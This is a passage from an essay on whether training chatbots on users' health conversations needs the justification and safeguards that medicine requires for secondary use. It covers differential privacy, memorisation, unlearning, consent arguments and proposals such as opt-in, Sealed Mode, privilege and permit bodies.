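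Pr[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) in S] + δ

Pr means probability, and e is about 2.718. The number ε, called the privacy budget, limits how much one person's data can raise the probability of any result. The number δ is a tiny allowance for cases where that limit fails.

Suppose S is the set of all models that would answer "depression" when someone types in the woman's name and clinic. If the company trained without her conversations, the chance of producing a model in S might be 1 in 10,000. The table shows the most her conversations could raise that chance, ignoring δ.

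| ε | Multiplier (e^ε) | Highest possible chance with her data |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 in 10,000 |
| 2 | 7.4 | 7.4 in 10,000 |
| 8 | 2,981 | About 30% |
| 16 | 8.9 million | No limit |

A company that announces "differentially private" training without publishing ε has said very little about how strong the protection is. The value of ε sets a worst-case limit, and models with a large ε often leak far less than that limit allows. The guarantee also doesn't cover what a model could work out about a person from other people's data. A model that has learned that a certain medicine is usually an antidepressant can still infer that someone who mentions taking it is probably being treated for depression.

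In the usual method, the training software calculates how each example would change the weights and scales down any change above a fixed cap to limit that example's influence. It then sums the changes from a large batch and adds random noise before updating the model. The noise hides whether any one example was included, but it also obscures some of what the developers wanted the model to learn.

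*VaultGemma* (2025) describes how Google's researchers used this method for the whole pretraining of a language model with one billion weights, with an ε of at most 2 and a δ of about one in nine billion. When they gave the model the openings of roughly a million training passages, they detected no memorisation, although every ordinary model in the same family showed some. VaultGemma was much less accurate than Gemma 3, an ordinary model of the same size. It scored 51.8 per cent against 71.3 on a set of easy science questions, and 11.2 against 39.8 on trivia. Gemma 3 also had a newer design and training recipe, so privacy probably accounts for only part of the gap. Google compares VaultGemma's quality to that of ordinary models from about five years earlier.

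VaultGemma's guarantee covers one sequence of 1,024 tokens, perhaps 700 or 800 words, whereas the definition above covers a person. Under the standard rule for combining such guarantees, someone whose writing fills ten sequences has an effective ε of up to 20, which is too large for the guarantee to mean anything. A chatbot company could do better because it knows which account each conversation came from, so it could treat all of an account's conversations as a single unit and cap their combined effect on the model. That would protect the woman with the lab report, but it would only partly protect her husband if his sister also asks the chatbot about his drinking from her own account.

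Adding privacy only at the fine-tuning stage takes less compute but also lowers quality. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) reports that a one-billion-weight Llama model scored 0.90 at sorting news stories by topic after ordinary fine-tuning, and between 0.75 and 0.77 after private fine-tuning with ε between 3 and 8. VaultGemma's score fell less under the same treatment, from 0.91 to between 0.83 and 0.84. The noise also protects only the fine-tuning data, not conversations the model memorised during pretraining.

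Differentially private training may lead medical models to make false statements. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, fine-tuned a model from 2021 on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles and had it write articles about recent AI products. An automated checker rated 37.7 per cent of its claims correct after ordinary fine-tuning, 33.8 per cent with ε at 16 and 31.6 per cent with ε at 8, the stricter setting. The model had scored 32.9 per cent before it saw the new articles, so at the stricter setting it had learned nothing measurable from them, and it made up details instead of leaving them out.

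Ramesh and colleagues found that a fact had to recur several times before a privately trained model learned it at all. This is intended, since the method is supposed to hide facts found in only one person's data. But patients with rare diseases are the easiest to identify and so need this protection most, and a model trained with it will learn the least about their illnesses. Common complaints, such as misunderstood cholesterol results, recur far more often in a company's millions of health conversations, so a model might lose much less about them.

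### What happens when a user deletes a chat

Deleting a chat removes the company's stored copy but has no effect on a model already trained on it.

Withdrawal is also incomplete in medicine. Under the European Health Data Space, an opt-out will not remove data from projects that already have a permit, and an American patient who revokes a signed authorisation can't undo what the hospital has already done in reliance on it. But a research project eventually ends, and its published tables don't contain the patient's words, whereas a company may build on a chatbot's weights for years.

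The only certain way to remove the effect of someone's data is to retrain the model without that data. Retraining a large model each time a user deleted a chat would be too expensive. A company can, however, leave deleted conversations out of its next model, and the leading companies release new models every few months. Withdrawal would then be slow but effective, provided the company removed the conversation from its training datasets as well as from the user's chat history, and started the new model from weights that had never been trained on it.

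Further training doesn't reliably remove text a model has already memorised. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Meditron on a new task and compared which passages from its earlier medical training it could reproduce before and after. Depending on the length of the prompt, between 62 and 87 per cent of the memorised passages from clinical guidelines were common to both versions. The guidelines were public documents rather than patients' records, and the fine-tuning was not meant to remove them. Still, a company that keeps training the same model can't assume that doing so removes last year's conversations.

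Some designs make retraining cheaper. Developers can split the data into parts, train a separate model on each and combine their answers, so that a deletion requires retraining only one of them. This is hard to do well with language models, which work better when trained on all the data together. A more practical option is to leave the main model unchanged and use the health conversations to train only an adapter, a small set of additional weights that the company can switch off. Rebuilding the adapter each month without data from people who have withdrawn would cost far less than rebuilding the model.

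Machine unlearning tries to remove the effect of particular data by adjusting a model's existing weights. A common approach is to reverse the training step on the unwanted text, making it less probable, while training normally on other text to preserve the model's general abilities. For some small, simple models, researchers can prove that the data's influence is gone. For large language models, they mostly test whether the model still produces the material, and a model may pass while the information remains recoverable. In experiments published in 2024, supposedly forgotten text came back after researchers rounded the weights to fewer digits, a routine step that reduces the memory a model needs. Other researchers recovered such text with a small amount of further training.

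Unlearning also suits large, well-defined targets, such as a set of novels, better than one person's conversations. The influence of a single chat may be too faint to measure, so neither the company nor the user could tell whether the procedure had worked. Most methods need the text that the model is supposed to forget, so a company that has already deleted a conversation on request cannot use them to unlearn it. A filter that blocks answers containing a person's name is easier to build and may prevent most actual harm, but it leaves the weights unchanged.

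### Orders to destroy a model

Regulators can require a company to delete a whole model. The Federal Trade Commission did this in 2021 with Everalbum, which had misled users about the face recognition feature in its photo storage app and had kept the photos of people who deactivated their accounts. The settlement required the company to delete the photos and the models and algorithms it had developed with them. In 2022 the company formerly known as Weight Watchers settled claims that its app for children had collected health information, such as weight and food intake, without proper parental consent. It paid $1.5 million and had to destroy algorithms built on the data.

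The reasoning behind these orders fits training well. A company that could keep the model after deleting unlawfully obtained data would keep most of the data's value. But these orders follow a finding or allegation that the company broke the law, and an individual user can't demand one. The companies involved also had fairly specialised products. A regulator would probably hesitate to order the destruction of a general chatbot, because hundreds of millions of people would lose a service over data that had contributed very little to it. It would be much easier to order a company to destroy a health adapter, which is another reason to keep health conversations out of the main model.

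### A research result or a copy of the records?

Health systems let anonymous results leave a secure environment but keep records inside, so the rules for a trained model depend on which of the two it resembles. The average blood pressure of 10,000 patients is clearly a result, because nobody can recover one patient's reading from it. *VaultGemma*, a paper from Google, states in a footnote that a model does not "contain" its training data in the sense of holding a copy, but stores attributes that let it generate some of that data in certain cases. This is a fair description of the weights, but the distinction would not help a patient whose former partner types in the details from an appointment card and gets back a page of her notes.

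In health law, the closest match to a model trained on health conversations is probably pseudonymised data, which only someone with the key can trace back to the patient. Similarly, most of what a model has memorised can be extracted only by someone who already knows enough about the patient. European access bodies will keep pseudonymised records inside the secure environment. The model should start under the same restriction, and the company should have to show that the model qualifies for the freer treatment given to anonymous results. The strongest evidence would be differentially private training with a small ε for each person. The European Data Protection Board's test for an anonymous model also puts the burden of proof on the company.

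Restricting access therefore works fairly well for training too. A company can keep the conversations in a closed system and record who opens them, and a hospital can run its own model for staff who are bound by confidentiality. Releasing a model to the public ends that protection for the model, and publishing its weights ends it permanently.

The inspection before release needs replacing, because nobody can find a diagnosis by reading billions of weights the way an official can spot a cell with one patient in a table of results. Testers would instead have to attack the model, as Ronaghi and colleagues did, with prompts based on what a relative, a colleague or a billing clerk might know, and compare the results for people whose data were in the training set with those for similar people whose data were not. A clean result would show only that those attacks had failed, but it would still be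 better evidence than a company's statement that it had removed the names.

Removing names from conversations is still worthwhile, because it takes away the easiest way to ask a model about a particular person. But it is a weak reason to skip asking that person's permission, since the rest of the conversation can still describe her. Training changes her right to object the most, because a late objection can still prevent further use of a hospital record but can't stop a model from using what it has already learned from her.

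## Should the health rule apply to chatbot conversations?

Nobody can easily take a conversation back out of a trained model, so a company that needs permission needs it before it trains. The argument for applying medicine's rule to chatbots has five steps:

1. People tell chatbots sensitive things in order to get help.
2. Training on those conversations serves a purpose beyond that help.
3. In health care, use beyond care needs its own justification and safeguards.
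4. The reasons for that rule hold for chatbots too.
5. So training on sensitive conversations needs its own justification and safeguards.

Consent is not part of the conclusion. Someone could accept every step of the argument and still think that a review board or a statute could justify the training without the user's agreement, as often happens with medical records.

### What people ask chatbots for

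In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), Tran, Lu and colleagues surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users. Nearly half had asked it for health or wellness advice, and more than a quarter had used it for mental health support. About 82 per cent considered chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive. Respondents generally rated them more sensitive than emails but less sensitive than phone calls.

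The same people doubted that their conversations would stay private. Asked whether they would, they gave an average response of 40 on a scale from 0 (strong disagreement) to 100 (strong agreement). Using a chatbot despite that doubt doesn't necessarily mean accepting exposure, though a company could argue that it does. A woman who can't see her doctor for three weeks may upload an abnormal lab result even though she dislikes the terms. Patients who worry about who can read their medical records also keep seeing doctors, and that doesn't count as agreement to every use of the records.

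Another objection is that a general chatbot has no single purpose. A clinic exists to treat people, so it is fairly easy to tell when it uses their records for something else. A chatbot also debugs code and drafts wedding speeches, so there is no obvious main purpose to compare training with. But the purpose can come from the request instead of the product, just as a prescription has a clear purpose even though the pharmacy also sells shampoo. The woman asked what her result meant, and that defines what counts as helping her. This works less well for someone who talks to a chatbot for companionship and asks for nothing in particular, but he does not seem to be asking the developer to train its next model either.

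### The benefit of a better model

Users do benefit from training. The woman may get a good explanation partly because the model learned from earlier users' conversations how people ask about lab results. A company could argue that if she keeps her conversations out, she benefits from other people's without contributing her own.

That is a good reason for her to agree if the company asks. Patients today benefit from trials that earlier patients joined, but doctors still ask them before enrolling them in new ones. The benefit also doesn't make training part of her care, because medicine treats work that helps later patients as secondary use, even when it is clearly worthwhile.

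A subtler objection compares the model to an experienced doctor, who uses what they learned from earlier patients to treat new ones without asking the earlier patients for permission. Müller (2022), in *Is there a civic duty to support medical AI development*, discusses a version of this argument about who owns health data. He replies that many people outside the confidential relationship between doctor and patient can search a database, and that some software can combine datasets to identify the people in them. Nobody can search or combine a doctor's memory in this way. The same reply works for a model that has memorised passages of its training text. It would not work if the developer could show that the model had kept only general lessons, such as that people often misread the units on a cholesterol test.

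### Is there a duty to contribute data?

Health data rules allow much reuse without asking the patient, but each use must fit a recognised ground, such as a waiver, a permit or a legal category like hospital operations. Porsdam Mann, Savulescu and Sahakian (2016) go further in *Facilitating the ethical use of health data for the benefit of society*, arguing that patients have a duty to let researchers use their records when the risk is minimal.

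They start from the philosopher Peter Singer's example of a child drowning in a shallow pond. A passer-by who can save the child and would only get muddy clothes ought to do it. They call this the duty of easy rescue, which requires a person to act when doing so is a small burden to them and a great benefit to someone else. The duty can also be collective, as it would be if everyone could together end a blood shortage by each posting a few millilitres of blood. They think research on medical records is similar. A study of a common drug's side effects could help a very large number of patients, while each person in the records bears only a slightly higher chance that someone will steal or misuse their data.

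To show how small that chance is, they estimate from US government figures that breaches at health care providers expose the records of about 0.02 per cent of Americans a year. Road accidents injure about 0.7 per cent. The breach figure leaves out firms that manage data for providers, which accounted for the great majority of exposed records. With those firms included, their own total is about 0.3 per cent a year. They exclude the firms for not carrying out health research, which is reasonable if the question is about a university study. But a chatbot company that stores conversations for hundreds of millions of people is more like these firms than like a university.

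They also argue that asking for consent damages research. In one review of studies, only about half of patients agreed to take part. After Hamburg began requiring consent for its cancer registry, registrations fell by 70 per cent and research on the registry stopped.

Even so, their proposal would not let a chatbot company train on any data it holds. Reviewers would first ask whether the research is likely to have significant public health or biomedical value, and reject it if not. They would then ask whether existing data would be enough, whether the data are sensitive, and whether security measures could make the risk minimal. If the risk remained more than minimal, researchers would need consent wherever practicable. The authors mention mental health as a subject that carries more risk.

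The woman's conversation mentions her depression. A secure computer system would protect the stored copy, but not anything that a publicly released model has memorised. The company can also easily ask for her consent while she is using the chatbot. Health researchers often can't ask because patients have died or moved away, but a chatbot company faces that problem only with abandoned accounts. So two of the best-known arguments for skipping consent, low risk and impracticability, give little support to a company that wants to fine-tune a public model on conversations like hers. A company might have a stronger case if it could prove that the risk was minimal, for example because it had removed names and used each conversation once among trillions of words. It would then have to persuade reviewers that a better general chatbot has significant medical value.

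Ploug's *In Defence of informed consent for health record research* (2020) rejects the duty itself. He points out that a duty of rescue is a duty to prevent harm, whereas Porsdam Mann and colleagues define theirs in terms of benefit. Buying an inflatable unicorn for a child who is happily bathing in a pond would cost little and please the child a lot, but nobody has a duty to do it. Records research also differs from rescue because it may find nothing, and its findings may never reach a clinic. People can prevent harm in other ways, such as giving blood or money. Ploug concludes that the duty is imperfect, meaning that people should help others but may choose how.

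He also thinks the harms go well beyond stolen records. Patients who distrust researchers may tell their doctors less. Research can also add to stigma. His example is a study of how much obese people cost the health service, which could encourage contempt for them even if nobody's record leaked. He argues that a research ethics committee can't weigh such harms on a patient's behalf, because it doesn't know what she values.

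Ploug's argument about stigma supports individual consent less well than he suggests. An obese patient who refuses to take part doesn't stop the study, and any resulting stigma would still affect her. She would only avoid having contributed to it, unless so many people refused that the researchers reconsidered. This kind of harm is a better argument for reviewing the purpose of the research before it begins. Consent is better at protecting her from harms that depend on her own data, including the main danger of training, which is that a model might reveal something about her.

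Müller applies the debate to medical AI and finds no general duty to supply data. He allows that a duty could exist for a few projects that meet strict conditions. Developers would have to make re-identification unlikely, collect only the data they need and explain openly what they were doing. The product would have to be likely to benefit everyone, whatever their income, and nobody could reuse the data for another purpose without consent.

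A general chatbot does surprisingly well on the condition about income. *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (Christakis, 2026) reports that only about 5 per cent of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users paid for it, so most people got the benefit free. But a general model is useful because people can put it to almost any purpose, so it fails the condition about reuse.

### The developer is not a doctor

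The privacy researcher Jennifer King told a US House subcommittee in November 2025 that general-purpose chatbots have no professional responsibility to put users' well-being ahead of the business. She meant it as a criticism, but a company could use the same fact to argue that the health rule shouldn't apply to chatbots. Patients confide in doctors because doctors take an oath and can lose their licence, and nobody has made chatbot users a comparable promise.

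The health rule already binds many people who are not clinicians, including insurers, billing contractors and receptionists. English courts can also infer a duty of confidence from the circumstances in which someone discloses information, whether or not the recipient belongs to a profession. A company could try to prevent such a duty from arising by stating in its terms that it trains on conversations and that staff may read them. If that worked, the company would be deciding for itself whether it owed its users confidence. Legislators can prevent this by requiring consent, as Washington State's did for uses of consumer health data that the person had not requested.

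The objection is stronger against one of medicine's reasons for confidentiality, that patients who fear exposure will avoid treatment and endanger themselves or others. Doubts about privacy don't seem to keep people away from chatbots. Most people in Tran and colleagues' survey doubted that their chats were private, yet many discussed their health with ChatGPT. Christakis believes uncertainty about privacy makes some users censor themselves or avoid the most valuable uses. That may be true, but Tran and colleagues asked which subjects people raised, not what they left out, so their survey can't settle the matter.

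Medicine's other reasons for the rule don't depend on deterrence. The woman disclosed her depression to get an explanation, and the disclosure was limited to that purpose whether she told a nurse or a program. If her employer learned of it, the harm would be the same either way.

Some evidence suggests that people worry more about other aspects of health care AI than about model training. *Understanding Users' Security, Privacy, and Trust Concerns in Healthcare AI Systems* (Nayan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 6,514 posts about the risks of health care AI in 14 medical communities on Reddit. Human oversight of the software was the subject of 31.6 per cent of the posts, and safety of 29.6 per cent. Model training was the third most common specific subject, at 13.1 per cent, and personally identifiable information came up in only 1.7 per cent. Many of the posts concerned tools that clinicians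 use, where a wrong answer could injure a patient, so it is not surprising that safety came up more often than training.

The developer's commercial purpose also weakens its position. Medicine relaxes its rules for reuse that benefits the public, such as disease registries and drug-safety studies, but a chatbot company trains its models to sell them. The developer can answer that European law also lets companies reuse health data for research and product development. However, the EHDS requires those companies to get a permit, accept supervision and publish their results, so a developer that cites it as a precedent should expect similar duties.

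### Would models get worse at health questions?

Excluding sensitive conversations could make chatbots worse at answering the people who most need good answers. The Yale-led experiment supports this objection, since training on real inpatient records made the model's diagnoses more accurate.

Relying on volunteers might also distort what the model learns. Reviews of medical research have found that people who consent differ from those who refuse in age, sex, race, education, income and health, but not in a consistent pattern. Some people who refuse have good reason to be wary. *Waiving the consent requirement to mitigate bias in observational precision medicine research* mentions mistrust among ethnic-minority participants in research on older people's mental health.

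Researchers dispute how much this bias matters even in medicine. Mark Rothstein and Abigail Shoben argued in 2013 that it is usually small and that statistical methods can correct much of it. Rolf Groenwold and colleagues replied that nobody can know its size, because nobody observes the people who refused. Ploug adds that researchers would have to show that bias was likely in a particular project and likely to harm patients, not just that it was possible.

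Chatbot developers can make up for refusals more easily than epidemiologists can. To find out how often a drug causes strokes, a researcher has to count strokes among people like those who refused to share their data, and may have no way of finding out about them. A developer needs enough examples of each kind of question. It can look for gaps by testing the model on questions from different groups, then pay volunteers from the groups the model serves badly for more examples. This would cost money and might still miss people with rare diseases.

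A company that relies on this objection could test it, so that users would no longer have to take its word. It could train one version of a model with health conversations and one without, have doctors grade both sets of answers, and publish the difference. If the difference were large, the company would have a real argument for some kind of exception.

### Judging the flow of information

The American philosopher Helen Nissenbaum developed another way to think about reuse, called contextual integrity. In her theory, a flow of information respects people's privacy if it fits the norms of the setting where they shared it. In Tran and colleagues' summary, a flow has five features: the type of information, the person it is about, the sender, the recipient, and the terms on which the information passes (the transmission principle). Under the norms of medicine, a doctor may send a patient's scan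 to a surgeon but not to the patient's employer.

This accounts for some cases that the line between primary and secondary use handles awkwardly. Reporting tuberculosis to a health department is secondary use, yet it fits a long-established norm of medicine. Gossip about a patient among the staff treating her violates such a norm, although it never leaves the care team. The theory also covers the woman's husband, because it distinguishes the person the information is about from the person who sends it.

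The theory counts against training on the lab report. Training may add recipients, including contractors who prepare the data and, if the model memorises any of it, strangers who type the right prompt. It would also change the terms, since the woman shared the report only to get an explanation and the company would keep what it can learn from it.

It is hard to decide which norms apply, because people use chatbots partly like a doctor, partly like a search engine and partly like a friend, and the norms of those settings differ. Norms can also change. If companies train on conversations for long enough, users may come to expect it, and a theory based only on expectations would then permit it. Nissenbaum argues that people should judge a new practice by how well it serves the aims of the setting. When someone wants health advice, those aims include being able to speak frankly, so an expectation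 that companies created through their default settings would not be enough to justify training.

Tran and colleagues surveyed 300 users, who each rated 30 short scenarios on a scale from 0 to 100. In each scenario, someone shared their ChatGPT conversations with an organisation. The researchers randomly varied who received the data, where, for what purpose, which conversations it included, whether the person had known, and whether the data had been anonymised and personal details removed.

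Only the safeguards made a detectable difference. Telling people nothing, rather than asking for their consent, lowered the appropriateness rating by about four points. Leaving in personal details lowered it by two, and not anonymising the conversations lowered it by a little over one. Respondents were no happier about a hospital than about a big technology company, or about studying the risks of AI than about personalising advertisements. They were no more protective of health conversations than of their conversations in general.

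Taken at face value, the results suggest that users want the same procedures for all their conversations, which is awkward for a rule that depends on purpose and applies only to health. But the effects were small, and people disliked nearly every scenario. Even the most protected ones, in which a hospital received anonymised data after asking for consent, averaged only about 41. The scenarios described the person as having been "asked for consent" without stating that she had agreed, which may have kept the ratings down. Participants might also have stopped noticing details after reading many similar scenarios.

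In another part of the survey, purpose did seem to matter. Respondents' average willingness to give a chatbot access to their past chats was 63 out of 100 for more personal answers, 48 for better search results and 27 for making their social media posts more popular. They were most comfortable when the chatbot used their conversations to help them in the chatbot itself, which is close to the idea of primary use.

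### Four rules and one lab report

If training needs its own justification, somebody has to decide what counts as one. King and colleagues propose letting users decide by opting in. Christakis proposes Sealed Mode, a protected part of a chatbot for sensitive subjects, where the company could not train on what people typed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested in June 2025 that conversations with AI might need something like the legal privilege that protects conversations with a lawyer or doctor. A fourth possibility is to extend the EHDS system to chat data, with an independent body that grants permits and a list of banned purposes. Each would treat the woman's lab report differently.

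| Rule | Could the company train on her lab report and messages? | Who bears the burden | How someone could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-in | Only if she agrees | The company, which has to ask and may get less data | An auditor compares the record of consents with the training data |
| Sealed Mode | Not if she uses the sealed part of the chatbot | The company, which has to build it; she has to choose it | Outside experts inspect the software, or a regulator certifies it |
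| AI privilege | Yes, as now | People who lose evidence in court | A judge rules when someone demands the conversation |
| Permit body | Only for an approved purpose, possibly without her agreement | The company, which has to apply, and whoever funds the body | Officials supervise the computer system and test the model before release |

#### Opt-in

King and colleagues want legislators to require opt-in consent for AI training and ensure that children are never included by default. They object that current defaults protect businesses' data better than the public's. They also want companies to filter health data and other sensitive details out of chats by default, whatever their retention policies.

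Opt-in would have to cover the feedback buttons too. In February 2026 Christakis compared five chatbots and found that at two or more of them, a thumbs-up or thumbs-down let the company train on the whole conversation, even if the user had opted out. If a woman clicked thumbs-down because one of these chatbots had misread her lab report, the company could train on the report.

King told Healthcare Brew that she wants people to have a choice but is wary of making them think hard about it. She added that outsiders have no access to internal data that would show what companies do. An opt-in law without audits would therefore depend on companies to describe their own practices truthfully, much like the present system. The woman's agreement also wouldn't cover her husband.

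#### Sealed Mode

Christakis proposes six safeguards for the sealed part of the chatbot. There would be no training or advertising there, any personalisation would stay there, and data would be kept only briefly. Staff could read conversations only in exceptional cases, and their access would be recorded. Encryption and secure hardware would limit what the company itself could read.

Sealed Mode could remember things, unlike the temporary chats that companies already offer. The woman could keep a profile of her conditions and medicines, see and delete it whenever she liked, and know that it would not affect her other chats. Christakis would allow narrow safety exceptions to the ban on training, but those would need careful drafting because safety reviews pick out some of the most sensitive conversations.

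One objection is that people would use the sealed part to hide misuse. Christakis answers that it could refuse requests unrelated to health, that software could still check for signs such as a threat of suicide, and that a person could intervene in serious cases. Refusing requests unrelated to health would deter someone who wanted help with a fraud, but it would also turn away the woman if she asked how to talk to her husband about money as well as his drinking.

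The sixth part is the most important because it would make the ban on training hard to break, rather than just a promise. Since 2024, Apple has run some AI features on servers designed so that the company can't read users' data, and outside researchers can inspect the software. Meta built a similar system for AI features in WhatsApp. A chatbot company that can't read the lab report can't train on it, but it also can't easily find out why the model misread the units unless the woman chooses to send the conversation to an engineer.

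None of the five health products launched in early 2026 had all six parts. Christakis also criticises the companies for offering privacy only in products that link medical records. Linking records raises difficult questions under European law, but a promise not to train does not, so the companies could have offered that protection in Europe at once. As with OpenAI's separate health space, many people would probably not use the sealed part, but a company could automatically apply the same protection to any conversation its software recognised as sensitive.

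For oversight, Christakis considers company declarations, technical standards and official certification. Declarations are the quickest but the hardest to verify, while certification is the most credible but might not keep up with the products. He doesn't choose between them, though he insists on some independent check.

#### Privilege

Legal privilege would protect the woman from a different danger. If she and her husband divorced, his lawyers might want her messages about her depression, as an employer's lawyers wanted a Talkspace client's messages to her therapist. Privilege would let her refuse to show her messages to a court. Altman raised the idea of privilege while OpenAI was resisting a court order to preserve users' chats in a copyright case. Christakis notes that a federal judge in the same litigation later upheld an order to hand over 20 million anonymised conversations.

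Privilege would not restrict training. It limits what courts can demand, and a doctor's own use of what a patient tells her falls under separate duties of confidentiality. A law that extended the privilege to chatbot conversations without those duties would protect companies from expensive demands for evidence while leaving them free to use the conversations. It might also mislead users, who could reasonably assume that a conversation "like talking to a doctor" stays out of the training data.

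Legislators could grant privilege only to conversations that the company neither trains on nor routinely reads. This would fit existing law, which generally protects a communication only if the people involved kept it confidential. It would also give companies a reason to offer something like Sealed Mode. But privilege could keep evidence from other people, such as someone suing over harm that a chatbot encouraged who needs another user's conversations to prove it.

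#### A permit body

Porsdam Mann and colleagues proposed a national authority, similar to a permit body, that could waive consent for valuable research on medical records and would answer to elected officials. It would also run a public fund for people harmed by a privacy breach, who would not have to prove that anyone was at fault. A similar fund for chatbot users would solve part of the problem that stopped Matt Dinerstein's lawsuit, but users would still have to show that the harm came from their conversations.

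Under this rule, the company would apply for permission to train on sensitive conversations for a stated purpose. Training a model to explain lab results might be approved, but training the next general model would be much harder to approve because the company couldn't name the uses in advance. The EHDS bans on advertising, on decisions that harm people and on addictive products would matter more for chats than for hospital records, since a company could use what people confide to keep them talking or to sell them things.

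The procedure would be slow. A company could wait eight months for data under the EHDS, while the leading companies release new models every few months. The body would also need expensive staff who could test whether a model had memorised conversations. Ploug and Müller would object that officials can't know whether the woman would approve of the project. That is a good reason for the company to ask her when it can. A permit makes more sense for people it can't ask, such as users who abandoned their accounts years ago, or her husband.

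The EHDS permit system does not currently cover this kind of training, because the company already holds the data. Christakis points out that a company running a private health service could also use its customers' data to study disease patterns or develop medicines without a permit. He warns of a two-track system, with the strictest rules for public researchers and looser ones for the largest private collections.

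To close that gap, European legislators would have to require organisations to get permits for using data they already hold. A hospital would then need a permit to count its own infections, unless the law made an exception for improving a service, which chatbot companies would be quick to claim.
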